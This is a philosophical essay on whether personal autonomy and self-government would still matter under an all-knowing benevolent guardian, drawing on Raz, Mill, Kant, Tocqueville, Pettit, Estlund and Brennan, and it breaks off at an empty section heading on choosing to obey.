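Philosophers' lists of goods partly overlap. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), named seven basic goods: life (which includes health), knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Parfit offered only examples, among them knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. Nussbaum's list has ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. None of the three lists pleasure or autonomy separately, although practical reason covers much of what people mean by autonomy.

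A list of goods does not explain why its items are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes theories that try to explain this by deriving the human good from the development of human nature. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka defended one in *Perfectionism* (1993). He argued that humans essentially have a certain kind of body and the ability to reason about what to believe and what to do, so the best life develops these physical, theoretical and practical powers to a high degree. A guardian that made everyone's decisions could still keep people fit and teach them physics, but it would give them little chance to develop their practical powers.

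A difficulty is that somebody could develop all her powers and still be miserable. Hurka (2019) later counted pleasure and love among the human goods, along with understanding and achievement.

### What survives when someone else decides

Pleasure remains more or less intact. Someone can enjoy a surprise party as much as one she planned herself. She may go without the pleasure of planning, but a guardian that understood her could replace it with another.

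Health depends little on making one's own decisions. Parents decide almost everything about a baby's health, and the baby is no less healthy for it. Nussbaum's list complicates this because it consists of opportunities, which adults may decline. A fasting man may be as undernourished as a starving one, but he could eat. A guardian that made fasting impossible would keep everyone nourished but remove that choice, so on Nussbaum's list even well-fed people would lack part of the good of health. How much that loss matters is less clear, since most people have no wish to fast.

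Knowledge can also stay on the list, since most of what anyone knows comes from lessons that somebody else chose. Editing it into the brain would be hard. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says that a machine would have to interpret and alter perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells without disturbing what was already there. Until machines can do that, people will have to go on reading and thinking. Bostrom also suggests that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, like a rare champagne. But if the guardian decides when people learn the answers, it controls what they know, including about the guardian itself.

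People also learn by choosing, and this kind of knowledge is more vulnerable. Someone who takes a job in a lighthouse and hates it learns what solitude is like for her and how far to trust her own enthusiasms. The guardian could have correctly told her this in advance, but she would then know it only as she knows facts about strangers.

A friendship can begin with someone else's decision, as when a teacher seats two children together and they are still friends at seventy. But the friends have to make many of the decisions within the friendship themselves. If a man visits his friend in hospital only because the guardian put it in his diary, his friend has company but little reason to feel loved. Bostrom makes a related point when he tells Bi that a robot could be a better parent than the child's own, and even look identical, without continuing the relationship the child already had.

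The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that love and friendship would disappear from a society in which nobody lacked anything. That seems wrong, because friends enjoy each other's company even when neither needs help.

Achievement means succeeding at something difficult through one's own efforts. A rower whose coach chooses her boat, diet and races still achieves something when she wins, but a chess player who takes every move from a hidden earpiece does not. Others can therefore choose a person's goals without depriving her of achievement, as long as they don't make the decisions that the skill consists of. Under deep redundancy, there is also the problem that nobody needs the result. Agatonović (2025) notes that work has traditionally been a means of human self-realization, and people in a utopia would have to find difficult things to do outside work.

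Practical reason is lost in any area of life that a person hands over completely. For Finnis, it means using one's intelligence to choose one's actions and way of life, and for Nussbaum, being able to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on one's plans. A woman could follow the guardian's reasoning and agree with it, as a reader can follow a proof she could never have found, and this would exercise some of the same abilities. But if her verdict never changed anything, she would be reasoning about her life without deciding how to live it.

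Practical reason is not quite the same as autonomy, because a person can use it constantly without directing her own life. A civil servant, for example, may reason very well all day about how to carry out policies she did not choose, in a career her parents chose for her.

### Raz on autonomy

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described autonomous people as controlling their own destiny to some degree, through successive decisions over their lives. He set three conditions:

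- mental abilities sufficient to form plans and carry them out;
- an adequate range of options;
- independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

Raz used two examples to explain what makes options adequate. The Man in the Pit has enough food but cannot climb out. He can make only trivial decisions, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Her survival depends on her decisions, but staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity. Neither leads an autonomous life, which requires a variety of options, some with lasting consequences, and time to think about something besides survival.

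Bostrom's utopians are free of the struggle to survive that consumes Raz's hounded woman, but they might end up like his man in the pit, with only trivial choices. They have more options than anyone in history, but if the guardian repairs every mistake by the next morning, choosing a career may come to matter no more than choosing when to take a nap. The guardian also threatens their independence. It coerces them if it imposes its decisions, and it could manipulate them merely by selecting what to tell them. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall also sees a tension between maintaining an environment that supports autonomy and eagerly welcoming technological change. One reason might be that people can plan their lives only if the occupations and customs they plan around will still exist in twenty years.

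Raz held that "autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good" (quoted in Penner, *Taking Raz Seriously*). A swindler gains nothing from having freely chosen to swindle. So a state that removes bad options, without infringing basic liberties, does not reduce the value of its citizens' autonomy. The guardian could remove many bad options on these grounds, but it could not leave each person with only the best option, because an adequate range includes many good options of different kinds.

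*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that these claims are too strong. Wall similarly argues that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. For example, a treasurer who cannot steal has no opportunity to be honest with the club's money. It is less clear that this makes her worse off rather than less admirable.

Penner also points to Raz's distinction between autonomy as a capacity and autonomy as an achievement, which means using that capacity with some success. A benevolent guardian might leave the capacity intact, so that people kept their wits, options and independence but followed the guardian's advice every time because it was always right. They would lose nothing if the benefit comes from having the capacity, but if it comes from using it, they may lose something by following good advice even when nobody makes them.

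### An item, a condition or neither

If autonomy is a separate item on the list, enough of the other goods can outweigh it. The American philosopher Richard Arneson takes this view. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) traces how he gave up a desire theory for an objective-list theory. His list includes autonomy, which he defines as pursuing and achieving goals adopted after reflection.

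The rival view is that other goods benefit a person only if she accepts them as good. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a misanthrope who thinks other people's love for him is worthless. In Dworkin's view, their love does not make his life better. Arneson answers with the example of Samantha, who writes an excellent poem but denies that it has any value because she has unthinkingly adopted a silly theory of aesthetics. He argues that the poem still makes her life better, though she would gain more if she appreciated it.

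Samantha's case is persuasive about endorsement, but endorsement is different from autonomy. She may have decided for herself to write the poem and then dismissed it, and somebody else could love a life that the guardian had arranged for her. Babies are a better test, because they have pleasure and health but no autonomy, so autonomy cannot be a condition of every good. Nor does a person have to direct her life as a whole to have friends or achievements. A nun who has vowed obedience to her abbess can have close friends and become a fine composer, though she does need control over the particular decisions that make up the friendship and the music.

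*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* objects that Arneson cannot treat autonomy as an ordinary item on a list of goods. His definition of autonomy includes reflection, so forcing something on a person who has thought about it and rejected it always damages her autonomy. The paper therefore proposes that an item should benefit someone only if she would not rationally reject it after reflection. But this damage could be small even if it always occurs. Friendship also includes an attitude, because friends have to care about each other, yet nobody concludes that other goods are worthless without friendship.

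Arneson himself questions how much protection a person's choices deserve. He imagines Tom, a healthy young man who wants to kill himself over a trivial disappointment, such as someone else adopting the pet rabbit he wanted. Tom knows he would soon get over it. His choice is informed and voluntary, but Arneson thinks it is permissible for others to stop him. He also observes that people who choose badly could gain much more from interference than people who choose well, and that they tend to be worse off already. Opposition to paternalism might therefore be "an ideology of the good choosers".

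Compared with the guardian, everyone is a bad chooser. Arneson gives three reasons for restraint in ordinary societies: the loss of autonomy may outweigh the gain, laws are too crude to fit each person, and singling out bad choosers stigmatises them. A guardian that knew everyone individually could fit its decisions to each person, and deciding for everyone would stigmatise no one. Only the loss of autonomy would remain, and nobody has been able to measure how much that counts.

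For Raz, autonomy does not add value to whatever it accompanies, as the swindler shows. But he thought that people in modern societies need it to prosper, because careers, marriages and much else in those societies depend on individual choice. He did not think a good life required it everywhere, since other societies might offer good lives of another sort. If he was right, we might need autonomy even if Bostrom's utopians did not, provided that they had grown up with institutions that did not depend on it. The change would be hardest for the first generation, who had been brought up to choose.

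### Games and choices that the guardian leaves open

Suits thought people who had everything would spend their time playing games. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This definition covers more than sports like golf. For example, Hurka expects people in such a society to build houses by carpentry and bricklaying because the work takes skill.

In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka argues that the difficulty of a game makes success in it valuable, and that choosing the game for its difficulty is valuable too. Because the game's goal is trivial, he places all the value in the process. This seems right, since running a marathon is a real achievement even though the runner could have taken the bus. But games can replace the difficulty of useful work, not its usefulness. Carrying water to a village by hand is a greater achievement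 if the village has no pipe.

John Tasioulas replies in the same publication that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* raises objections to both views. If Tasioulas is right, the utopians lose less, because play doesn't depend on anyone needing the result.

*Book Review* doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict exactly how much a person would lift after two years of the perfect training programme for her genes, the gold medal would go to whichever gifted lifter missed no sessions. A rival who missed one to attend his mother's funeral would be out of contention. Winning would still be difficult, but few people would bother to watch. Yorke (2018) argues that we cannot now imagine the games of a post-instrumental culture, which is a reason to distrust confident descriptions of how satisfying they would be, including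 Suits's.

Choices are harder to protect than games. A climber who knows that the guardian will catch her if she slips still faces a difficult climb, but she isn't risking her life. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without rescue machines, where people who fall will die. *Book Review* imagines a climber in such a zone who is at the bottom of a crevasse, shouting that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. If the guardian rescues her, she was never in the danger she asked for, but if it doesn't, it lets her die for a decision she no longer accepts. She might agree on a safe word beforehand, but being able to call for rescue would remove the danger again.

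The zones could be for ordinary activities as well as dangerous ones. People might move to one to farm, marry or run a school without the guardian's help, and live with the results. Their autonomy would be real as long as the guardian neither steered them nor undid what they chose. Their decisions would be their own even if the guardian would have chosen better, just as a man's decisions are his own even if he could have phoned a wiser sister. A child whose father lets her pick between two coats has less autonomy, because he has already decided that she is going out, when, and how warmly dressed.

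Somebody also has to decide where the zones are, who may enter them, and whether to allow any without a safe word. *Book Review* suggests that politics over such open questions could remain a source of meaning in utopia. If the guardian settled these questions too, people could run their own lives inside the zones but would have no say over the rules that set them up.

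## The good despot and the kindly master: why self-government might matter

People inside the guardian's zones would have personal autonomy but no self-government. Plato thought most people should have no share in government and would be better off without one. In the *Republic* he compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors fight over who will steer, although none of them has learned how, and they dismiss the one person who has studied the stars and winds as a useless stargazer. In Plato's ideal city, philosophers rule because they know how to. They take full charge only at fifty, after decades of mathematics, argument and junior office, and they own almost nothing, so they cannot grow rich by governing. They would rather be doing philosophy, and Plato thought this reluctance made them better suited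 to rule.

Late in the *Republic*, Plato writes that everyone does best under the rule of wisdom, preferably their own, but somebody else's if they have none. Parents govern children this way until the children can govern themselves. Plato doubted that many adults ever reach that stage.

Philosophers now call rule by those most likely to decide correctly "epistocracy". *Why Not Epistocracy* (Estlund, 2003) takes an early objection to it from Aristotle. The best candidate in a college entrance test would score lower than the top few candidates working together, and the same is probably true of political questions, so even the wisest person in the city should not decide alone. But Aristotle admitted that someone might be so much wiser than everybody else that consulting others could only do harm, and he thought such a person should rule. His objection also doesn't show that everyone should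 have a vote, because, as Estlund points out, the wise could listen to everyone's opinions and then decide among themselves.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz gave a more modest defence of following better judges. In *The Morality of Freedom* he argued that authorities exist to serve the people under them. Normally, someone has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following their instructions than by deciding for herself. Suppose a woman is rewiring her kitchen. She has good reason to avoid starting a fire, and she is more likely to avoid one by following the wiring regulations than by trusting her own judgement about which cable to use. She has to follow them even when they seem fussy, because if she obeyed only the rules she agreed with, she would be relying on her own judgement again and could make the mistakes the rules would have prevented.

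On this account, a government tends to have more authority over some citizens than over others. The regulations might bind the woman but not an engineer who understands cables better than the officials who wrote them. Governments therefore tend to have less authority than they claim.

Raz later added that an authority of this kind is legitimate only on matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Few people care about choosing their own cable, but a woman could reasonably turn down a matchmaker with an excellent record because she wants to choose her own spouse.

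A guardian that judged better than everyone on every subject would always pass Raz's main test, so only the exception would limit its authority. Raz did not list the matters that the exception covers. Marriage and religion are obvious candidates, taxes and harbours less so. It is also odd to say that one voter among forty million decides for herself, and if she votes for the losing side, she has to live with other people's decision. Anyone defending self-government against better judges therefore has to explain why a share in collective decisions is worth having.

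### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill set out to refute an old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He first granted the despot good laws, the best people in every post, and taxes as light and fair as circumstances allow. Mill noted that this was a large concession, because such a ruler would have to be all-seeing as well as good. The ruler would need detailed, correct information about every branch of government in every district, and would have only twenty-four hours a day to use it.

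Mill then asked what sort of people would live under this ruler. He expected their intellect to suffer first, because hardly anyone bothers to think when thinking will change nothing. A few scholars would carry on for pleasure, officials would learn some rules of administration, and families would still have to manage their own affairs. But most people would know about public matters only in the way that someone who has never handled a tool knows about a trade.

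Their moral concern would shrink too. Mill wrote that "the food of feeling is action", and he thought that someone who has nothing to do for his country will stop caring about it. Even religion would narrow to a concern with one's own salvation. People would turn to making money and then to amusing themselves, and would accept bad government as a natural event they could not control.

A good despot might try to prevent this by allowing a free press, letting towns run their own affairs and consulting an elected council. But according to Mill, a public with its own opinions will sooner or later disagree with him. He must then give way, which makes him a constitutional king, or else crush the opposition or face a conflict he will eventually lose. Education leads to the same difficulty, since people who learn to use their minds come to want control of their own actions. Mill's example was the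 eighteenth-century French philosophers, whose teachers had been Jesuits.

Mill concluded that in a fairly advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because he leaves people less able to resist the next ruler. Mill thought two generations of mild rule under Augustus had prepared the Romans to put up with Tiberius. But he accepted temporary dictatorship in an emergency, provided the dictator used his power to remove obstacles to freedom.

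Mill's historical evidence for all this is thin. He contrasts Greece and Rome with "Oriental" peoples, whom he assumes to be stagnant. He also thought despotism acceptable for peoples he considered barbarous, as long as it improved them, and he had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India without Indians' consent. His argument therefore applies only to despotism that holds people back. A despot who could show that his subjects were becoming more capable every year could answer it, at least for now.

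### Are interests safe with someone else?

Mill's other argument, later in the same chapter, is that people's interests are secure only when they can stand up for them and are in the habit of doing so. Rulers who wish excluded people well may still overlook or misjudge their interests. Parliament contained no working men, and Mill doubted that its members ever looked at a question, such as strikes, as a working man would, although he thought many of them sincerely wanted to help.

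The developmental argument is about what happens to people who take no part in government. It gives a reason to object to a despot who governs superbly but whose subjects grow dull. The protective argument does not, because it is about what the government does to its subjects.

The best-known evidence for the protective argument is Amartya Sen's claim, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. Governments that face elections and a free press have a strong motive to prevent famines, and they hear about food shortages sooner. During the Chinese famine of 1958–61, which according to Sen killed close to 30 million people, local officials reported harvests that did not exist. At one point the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did, and no opposition party or newspaper could correct it. This could happen even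 under well-meaning rulers if they lacked the complete knowledge that Mill granted his despot.

Critics of Sen cite deaths from hunger in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both countries had contested elections. How much these cases weaken his claim depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. A comparison Sen made with the economist Jean Drèze in 1989 is a bigger problem for it. India had avoided famine since independence, but its ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the additional deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine roughly every eight years. Elections seem to protect people better against disasters that make the news than against chronic malnutrition and poor clinics.

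Defenders of benevolent autocracy usually point to economic growth, especially in Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether individual rulers affect growth by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth tended to change after an autocrat died, but they found no such pattern for democratic leaders. So an able autocrat may well make a country richer, but an incompetent one can do as much damage.

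Incompetence appears to be more common. *How Often Do Dictators Have Positive Economic Effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) found that autocrats with unusually good growth records were no more common than chance would predict, while those with unusually bad records were more common than chance would predict. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years. Income is a poor measure of wellbeing, and estimates like these depend on how researchers classify governments. Still, the findings give little support for autocracy as a policy, because a country that adopts it can't ensure that it gets a ruler like Lee.

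### The father and the shepherd

For Kant, a paternal ruler wrongs his subjects even if he correctly identifies what would make them happy. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, he described a government that treats its subjects like young children, who cannot tell what is good for them and must wait for their father to decide how they should be happy. Kant called this the greatest despotism imaginable. He argued that nobody may force others to be happy in his way, since each person may seek happiness as he sees fit if he leaves others the same freedom.

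This objection concerns what the state may aim at, and it is not an argument for democracy. In the same essay Kant denied the vote to women and to men who worked as servants, and he denied everyone the right to rebel. His objection to paternal government would apply to an elected parliament that told people how to be happy, but not to a monarch who protected people's freedom and left their happiness to them. Kant therefore offers a strong defence of personal autonomy but a weak one of self-government.

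In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville worried that people would choose to live under an immense "tutelary" government. He imagined it as mild and far-sighted. It looks after its citizens' pleasures, manages their main concerns and would gladly spare them the trouble of thinking. Unlike a father, who prepares his children for adulthood, it tries to keep its citizens in childhood. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it covers society with small, complicated rules that wear down people's will, until the nation is like a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd.

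Tocqueville described a decay much like the one Mill feared, but in citizens who vote. They briefly leave their dependence to pick their masters and then return to it, consoling themselves that they chose their own guardians. If he was right, regular elections give people little self-government when officials decide everything in between. Tocqueville put more trust in town meetings, juries and voluntary associations, where people have to deal with one another about a road or a school. But he was making a prediction, and a welfare state may also free people from worries that would otherwise leave them no time for town meetings.

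### The kindly master

Mill wrote that people under an indulgent despot, however much liberty he allowed them, could never forget that they were "legally slaves". This was partly a point about how they would feel. The political philosopher Philip Pettit bases his theory of freedom on the idea that they would be unfree whatever they felt.

Pettit's main example is a Roman slave whose master is gentle and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him and do more or less as he likes. As Pettit told Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, the Romans did not consider such a man free, because he did as he liked only while his master allowed it. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, explains how Pettit uses the case against the common view that freedom is the absence of interference. On that view, a slave with a sufficiently kind owner is free, which Pettit considers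 absurd.

Pettit told Mounk that American colonists had made a similar complaint in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed them, but declared in an associated act that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished, so the colonists still had a master.

In *Republicanism* (1997) Pettit proposed that one party dominates another if it has an arbitrary power to interfere in some of the other's choices. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains the parts of this definition:

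- Interfering with a choice means removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.
- The power is arbitrary if it is unchecked, so that its holder can interfere more or less at will. Whether the holder would use it well makes no difference.
- The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts.

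The dominating party must know that it has this power, but the person under it doesn't have to. On Pettit's view, a woman who learns years later that her employer could have sacked her for her politics was unfree at the time, even if she spoke her mind every day. Domination also comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so an employer can dominate someone while having far less power than a slave owner.

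Pettit thinks people have enough security if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. He does not ask for protection against every conceivable interference, which no law could provide. Social disapproval is sometimes enough to restrain a rich neighbour, but people usually need laws on matters such as divorce, dismissal and contracts. Those who cannot earn a living also need an income, because desperate people sign contracts that put them in someone's power.

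### When is a government not a master?

A state that passes such laws interferes with everybody and has far more power than any employer, so it could become a master itself. In *Republicanism*, Pettit argued that to prevent this, people need not have consented to each decision but must always be able to contest it effectively, which they cannot do if the ruler can ignore every complaint.

Pettit now distinguishes three powers that would make a state dominate its citizens, and suggests a check on each. A state could stop people from leaving, so they need a right to leave. It could single some of them out, so they need general laws and independent courts. And it could impose whatever general laws it liked, so they need elections and the freedom to challenge officials in court, in the press and in the street.

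Pettit adds a test for whether the checks are good enough. Suppose the government decides to build a prison behind a woman's house. She will be unhappy, but she should have good reason to see the decision as tough luck and not as somebody's ill will. In his view, she has good reason if the system would have chosen the same site even without any hostility towards her, and she shares equally in controlling that system. She may still campaign to have the prison moved.

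Mill's good despot fails this test even if he chooses the best site in the country. He might hold hearings, read every letter and change his mind when the objections are good, but he does so only by choice and can stop at any time.

### Does power that nobody uses do any harm?

The kindly master never sells the slave, beats him or gives him an order. What, then, can the slave complain about, apart from the chance that the master will change? In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that Pettit's followers worry about what could happen when they should worry about how things actually are. He thinks the real objection to slavery and caste is that they make some people the inferiors of others.

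Pettit replies that the objection confuses two kinds of possibility. A stranger might one day acquire the power to lock a woman up, and she should worry about that only to the extent that it is likely. But if the law already lets her husband lock her up, he has that power over her now, however unlikely he is to use it. Pettit illustrates the disagreement with the marriage in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If inferiority were the whole problem, he argues, Nora's husband Torvald could solve it through goodwill and regret about his legal power over her. Pettit thinks the law would also have to change.

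This reply shows that domination is real, but not that it always makes a life go worse. It usually does, because people who depend on someone's goodwill flatter him, watch his moods, keep quiet about his mistakes and have reason to dread his heir. These are losses on any theory of wellbeing. The hard case is the woman who never knew about her employer's power and whose behaviour it never affected. A hedonist must say she lost nothing. A desire theorist can say she lost something if she wanted to be in nobody's power, and an objective-list theorist can add independence to the list. Pettit presents non-domination as a kind of freedom and a standard for judging institutions, so he can hold that she was wronged even if her life went no worse.

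Kolodny also argues that nobody could escape domination on Pettit's terms. If the people have enough power to restrain the state, together they have unchecked power over each individual. Pettit answers that the people are like drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. They can't form any plan they like, as a single agent could. This answer is persuasive for a scattered public with no settled divisions, but less so where a permanent majority votes against the same minority at every election, since the constitution lets that majority act together by voting. The minority would have to rely on the courts and on the majority's willingness to obey them.

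### More votes for the wise

Even if people should have some control over their government, they might not deserve equal control. Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but he wanted the better educated to have two or more. University graduates and members of the professions would qualify, and so might bankers and employers, whose work he took as evidence of intelligence. Anyone else, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing an examination. But Mill held that those with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else.

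Estlund identifies two motives for Mill's scheme. Mill wanted to stop the largest class from passing laws in its own interest without persuading anyone outside it. He also thought that institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. Estlund takes the proposal seriously because it combines Aristotle's point that everyone contributes with Plato's point that the wise contribute more.

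Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), goes further and argues for taking the vote away from incompetent citizens. He begins with jurors who ignore the evidence, or who convict because of a conspiracy theory or because the defendant is a Muslim. Enforcing their verdict would be unjust, he argues, even if the defendant were guilty, because they reached it in an unacceptable way. From such cases Brennan derives a "competence principle", under which nobody may use force to deprive people of life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that come from an incompetent or morally unreasonable body.

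Brennan then applies the principle to elections. Voters choose governments that can start wars and deepen recessions, and citizens who voted the other way cannot opt out. Voters also have little reason to inform themselves, because a single vote almost never changes the result. He suggests an exam for voters, like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. Many people argue that everyone subject to power should have a say in it, but Brennan replies that a vote also gives power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power.

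The jury is an imperfect comparison because voters have to live under the government they choose, while jurors don't serve the defendant's sentence. But Brennan's remark about single votes also creates a problem for Mill. Mill thought that a despot's subjects would stop thinking about politics because their thoughts would have no effect. If he was right, millions of voters should stop thinking about it too. Mill could reply, like Tocqueville, that people learn public spirit on juries and in parish offices, where one person's opinion does have an effect. That would be a good reason for local self-government but a weaker one for national elections.

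### Experts and bosses

In his best-known reply to epistocracy, as Brennan reports it, Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some citizens know these answers better than others do, but he denies that knowing more gives anyone the right to rule. A nutritionist may know what I should eat, but she doesn't have the right to make me eat it. We can tell an expert, "You may know better, but who made you boss?" Estlund calls overlooking this question the expert/boss fallacy.

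Brennan replies that he does not claim experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people should not be. This is a fair answer if there is a fixed standard of competence that most people could meet, as there is for driving. It is much weaker if the standard depends on who else is available. Compared with Plato's philosophers or the guardian, every human voter would count as incompetent, so taking the vote from the incompetent would leave the experts in charge.

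Estlund also argues that political power needs a justification that everyone can accept, except people whose objections are crazy or vicious. A true claim can fail this requirement. Even if the pope were the best judge of political questions, Estlund writes, people could deny it without being unreasonable, so his wisdom could not justify his ruling them.

Mill's scheme seems to have a better chance, since nearly everyone agrees that education helps people to govern well. But Estlund points out that educated people may also be mostly rich, white or male, for instance, and that the blind spots that go with this may cancel the benefit. A reformer could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matched the population in race, class and sex. A sceptic could still suspect that the sample contained too many bigots, since bigotry is hard to measure, or that it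 had some other unnoticed bias. Estlund argues that these suspicions are reasonable given the history of such schemes. Southern US states, for example, once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

The argument might seem too broad, since one can suspect any group of an unknown bias. Estlund partly agrees, conceding that his argument also blocks defenses of equal voting that appeal to the special insight of rural people or victims of injustice. Brennan accepts the requirement too, and admits that his examination would probably violate it. He concludes that epistocracy is unjust but less unjust than democracy, and that it would probably give better results, although he says we do not know for sure.

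Evidence from Brazil suggests that the results might not be better for everyone. In the 1990s the country replaced paper ballots, on which voters had to write a name or number, with machines that showed the candidates' photographs. Many people with little schooling had been spoiling their ballots by mistake, so the machines in effect gave them the vote. The economist Thomas Fujiwara found in 2015 that state governments then spent more on public health care, and that fewer women with little education had underweight babies. Brennan's examination would instead take votes away from people with little schooling. Well-informed voters might have chosen governments that spent the money just as well, but they had not done so before the machines arrived.

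### If the ruler were perfect

Mill imagined a ruler who knows everything relevant and wants only what is best for the people. Mill's protective argument does not work against such a ruler, and the evidence about famines and autocrats does not either, since he would know how much grain there was. Brennan's principle even favours him, because he is the only fully competent decision-maker in the country.

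The developmental argument still partly holds. If the ruler cares how his subjects' lives go, and their minds are wasting away because they have nothing to decide, he will notice and start handing decisions back. Raz's exception would also require him to hand back decisions wherever deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. So the best possible despot might choose to give up absolute rule, much as the kings of Bhutan introduced elections. But he might instead keep his subjects' minds active with orchestras, farms and difficult games. They would then lack only political skill, and they would have no practical use for it while he lived. Unless he is a machine that doesn't die, Mill's worry about Augustus and Tiberius returns at his death.

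Estlund's requirement also counts against even a perfect ruler at first, because his subjects can reasonably doubt that he is perfect, particularly if most of what they know about his record comes from him. After two hundred years of flawless government the doubt might become unreasonable, but it would still be fair to ask who gave him the right to rule.

Kant's and Pettit's objections apply even to a ruler who makes no mistakes. For Kant, he wrongs people by forcing his idea of happiness on them, and for Pettit, he dominates them as long as nobody can check his power. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied Pettit's argument to a benevolent AI. Both objections are compatible with the view that others could promote people's wellbeing better than people do themselves, so a welfarist will not accept them unless freedom from a master is part of wellbeing.

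The ruler could answer most of the remaining objections by asking permission. Suppose his subjects vote to let him govern and keep the power to dismiss him, with courts and an army that will enforce their decision. He is then no longer their master, because they can take back the decisions they have delegated to him. For the first few years they could judge his work against their memory of governing themselves. Their grandchildren would have no such memory, and if Mill was right about what happens to people who never have to think about public affairs, they would be unable to tell when to use their power to dismiss him.

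## When the law lets one person decide for another

A people that can still dismiss its ruler has not permanently given up self-government. Individuals sometimes try to give up more than that, and courts must decide which of their agreements to uphold. English law treats a contract to become a slave as void, however well the person understands it. It gives some weight to a psychiatric patient's request that doctors overrule her the next time she refuses treatment. It also lets relatives, doctors and judges decide for adults who cannot decide for themselves, many of whom never agreed to this.

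### The slavery contract

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill approves of courts that refuse to enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. This position is awkward for him, because elsewhere in the chapter he defends people's right to run risks. Mill would let the state make shops label poisons, since no buyer can wish not to know what he has bought, but he opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale. He thinks a sane adult about to do something dangerous should be warned but not held back by force.

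Mill respects a man's voluntary choices because they are evidence that he finds what he chooses desirable or at least bearable, and because he will usually do best by pursuing his good in his own way. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty. Staying with his master is then no evidence that he can bear it, because he cannot leave. The usual reason for respecting his choice no longer applies, and Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

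When a servant who is free to leave keeps turning up for work, that is some evidence that the job suits him. Staying is not evidence of this in any arrangement that people cannot leave, so a ruler whose subjects can neither leave nor dismiss him learns nothing from the fact that they are still there.

Saunders argues in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* that Mill's ban on selling oneself into slavery does not appear to fit his own rule against interfering with conduct that affects only the person himself. Saunders proposes that Mill should have allowed interference only to prevent harm to which the victim does not consent. On that version, slavery seems to become objectionable once the slave wants to leave and the master stops him. This is a good reason not to return runaways, but not a reason to stop a willing slave from serving.

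Sneddon explains that Gerald Dworkin read the ban as a protection for later choices and turned that reading into a general principle of justified paternalism. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* teaching notes consider a related reading, in which liberty matters because people need it to develop themselves. The notes point out that this would also count against drink and drugs, which Mill wanted to permit. They suggest that his real target was marriage, which strict divorce laws had turned into a lifelong contract. Mill does discuss marriage soon afterwards, though he thinks a spouse who leaves may still have obligations to the children and the other spouse.

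In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg took a different view of what liberty protects. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he based his opposition to hard paternalism on a doctrine of personal sovereignty. A sovereign person has authority over her own life, much as a nation has authority over its territory, whether or not she uses it well. This right to decide is different from having many options later. If others may stop her from selling herself into slavery because she would be less free afterwards, they are deciding how much freedom she should keep, and she is not sovereign.

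Feinberg could still refuse to enforce the contract. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he argued that a wish to become a slave is so suspicious, and tests of whether it is voluntary so costly and unreliable, that the state might reasonably presume every such wish involuntary. This would make the ban a form of soft paternalism, but it would also make it depend on how good the tests are. If psychiatrists could show beyond doubt that a man understood the contract, was under no pressure and still wanted it, Feinberg could no longer object for the man's sake.

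A slavery contract is worth little to the master unless police and judges will bring back a slave who runs away, so a court might object to its own part in enforcing it. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a court may refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract because it does not want to help one person exploit another, whatever would be best for the weaker party. If the state declares the slavery contract void, the man can still serve his master until he changes his mind.

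### Can someone choose to obey and remain autonomous?

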